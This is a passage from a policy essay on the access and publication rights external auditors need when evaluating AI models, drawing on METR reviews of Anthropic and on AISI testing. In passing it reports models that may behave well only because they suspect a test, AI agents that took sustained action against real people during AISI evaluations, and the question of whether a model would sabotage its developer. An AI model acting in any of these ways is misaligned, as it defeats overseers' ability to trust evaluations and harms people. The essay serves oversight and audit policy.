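
For many public uses, the top row is enough. The Canadian auditors needed no special access to find that the tax agency's chatbot was unreliable. Auditors with deep access to a model can also miss a fault. Neumann and Singh point out that even when a developer publishes its model's weights, the software others build around the model may remain a black box.

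The case for more access is strongest for claims about behaviour. If a model can suspect a test without writing so, an auditor who only sends queries can't tell whether it is behaving well only because of the test. Anthropic's 43% figure depended on tools that look inside the model, so producing or checking it requires that kind of access.

Two recent METR reviews show how the terms of a review affect what evaluators can check and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. They could check whether the argument held together, but not whether the tests had gone as described. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November,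 examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The evaluators had much closer access than in the first review, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They could freely share their main conclusions, and they published a table of the important evidence that they could and could not discuss.

So the better-informed review gave its readers less of the evidence. An auditor needs both the right to see evidence and the right to publish it, and having one does not guarantee the other. An SAI decides what its report says, within the law on secrets. METR had to accept the company's redactions but kept the right to disclose that they had been made, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

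Anthropic defended the November redactions by saying they removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious concern, and it is partly about safety as well as profit, since faster rivals may take less care. But, like the worry about misuse, it is a reason to restrict what an auditor publishes rather than the auditor's access.

A better argument against wide access is that testing dangerous models is dangerous. Even at AISI, a well-funded government institute, AI agents took sustained action against real people during tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. A dozen audit institutions each running models without safeguards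 would multiply that risk. They would do better to send staff to one secure facility, or to check a specialist body's work there.

More access doesn't remove uncertainty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly unsure how to weigh it. An auditor given a model's weights but no suitable tools or staff would learn little from them. Access should match the claim being tested. Testing whether a public chatbot answers correctly requires queries, while testing whether a model would sabotage its developer requires transcripts, readings from inside the model and records of how the tests were built.

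Preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal errors. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and so found its fourth incident.

At present, the developer decides who gets access to a model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. AISI had pre-release access again for version 5.2, the model in which it found the 96%.
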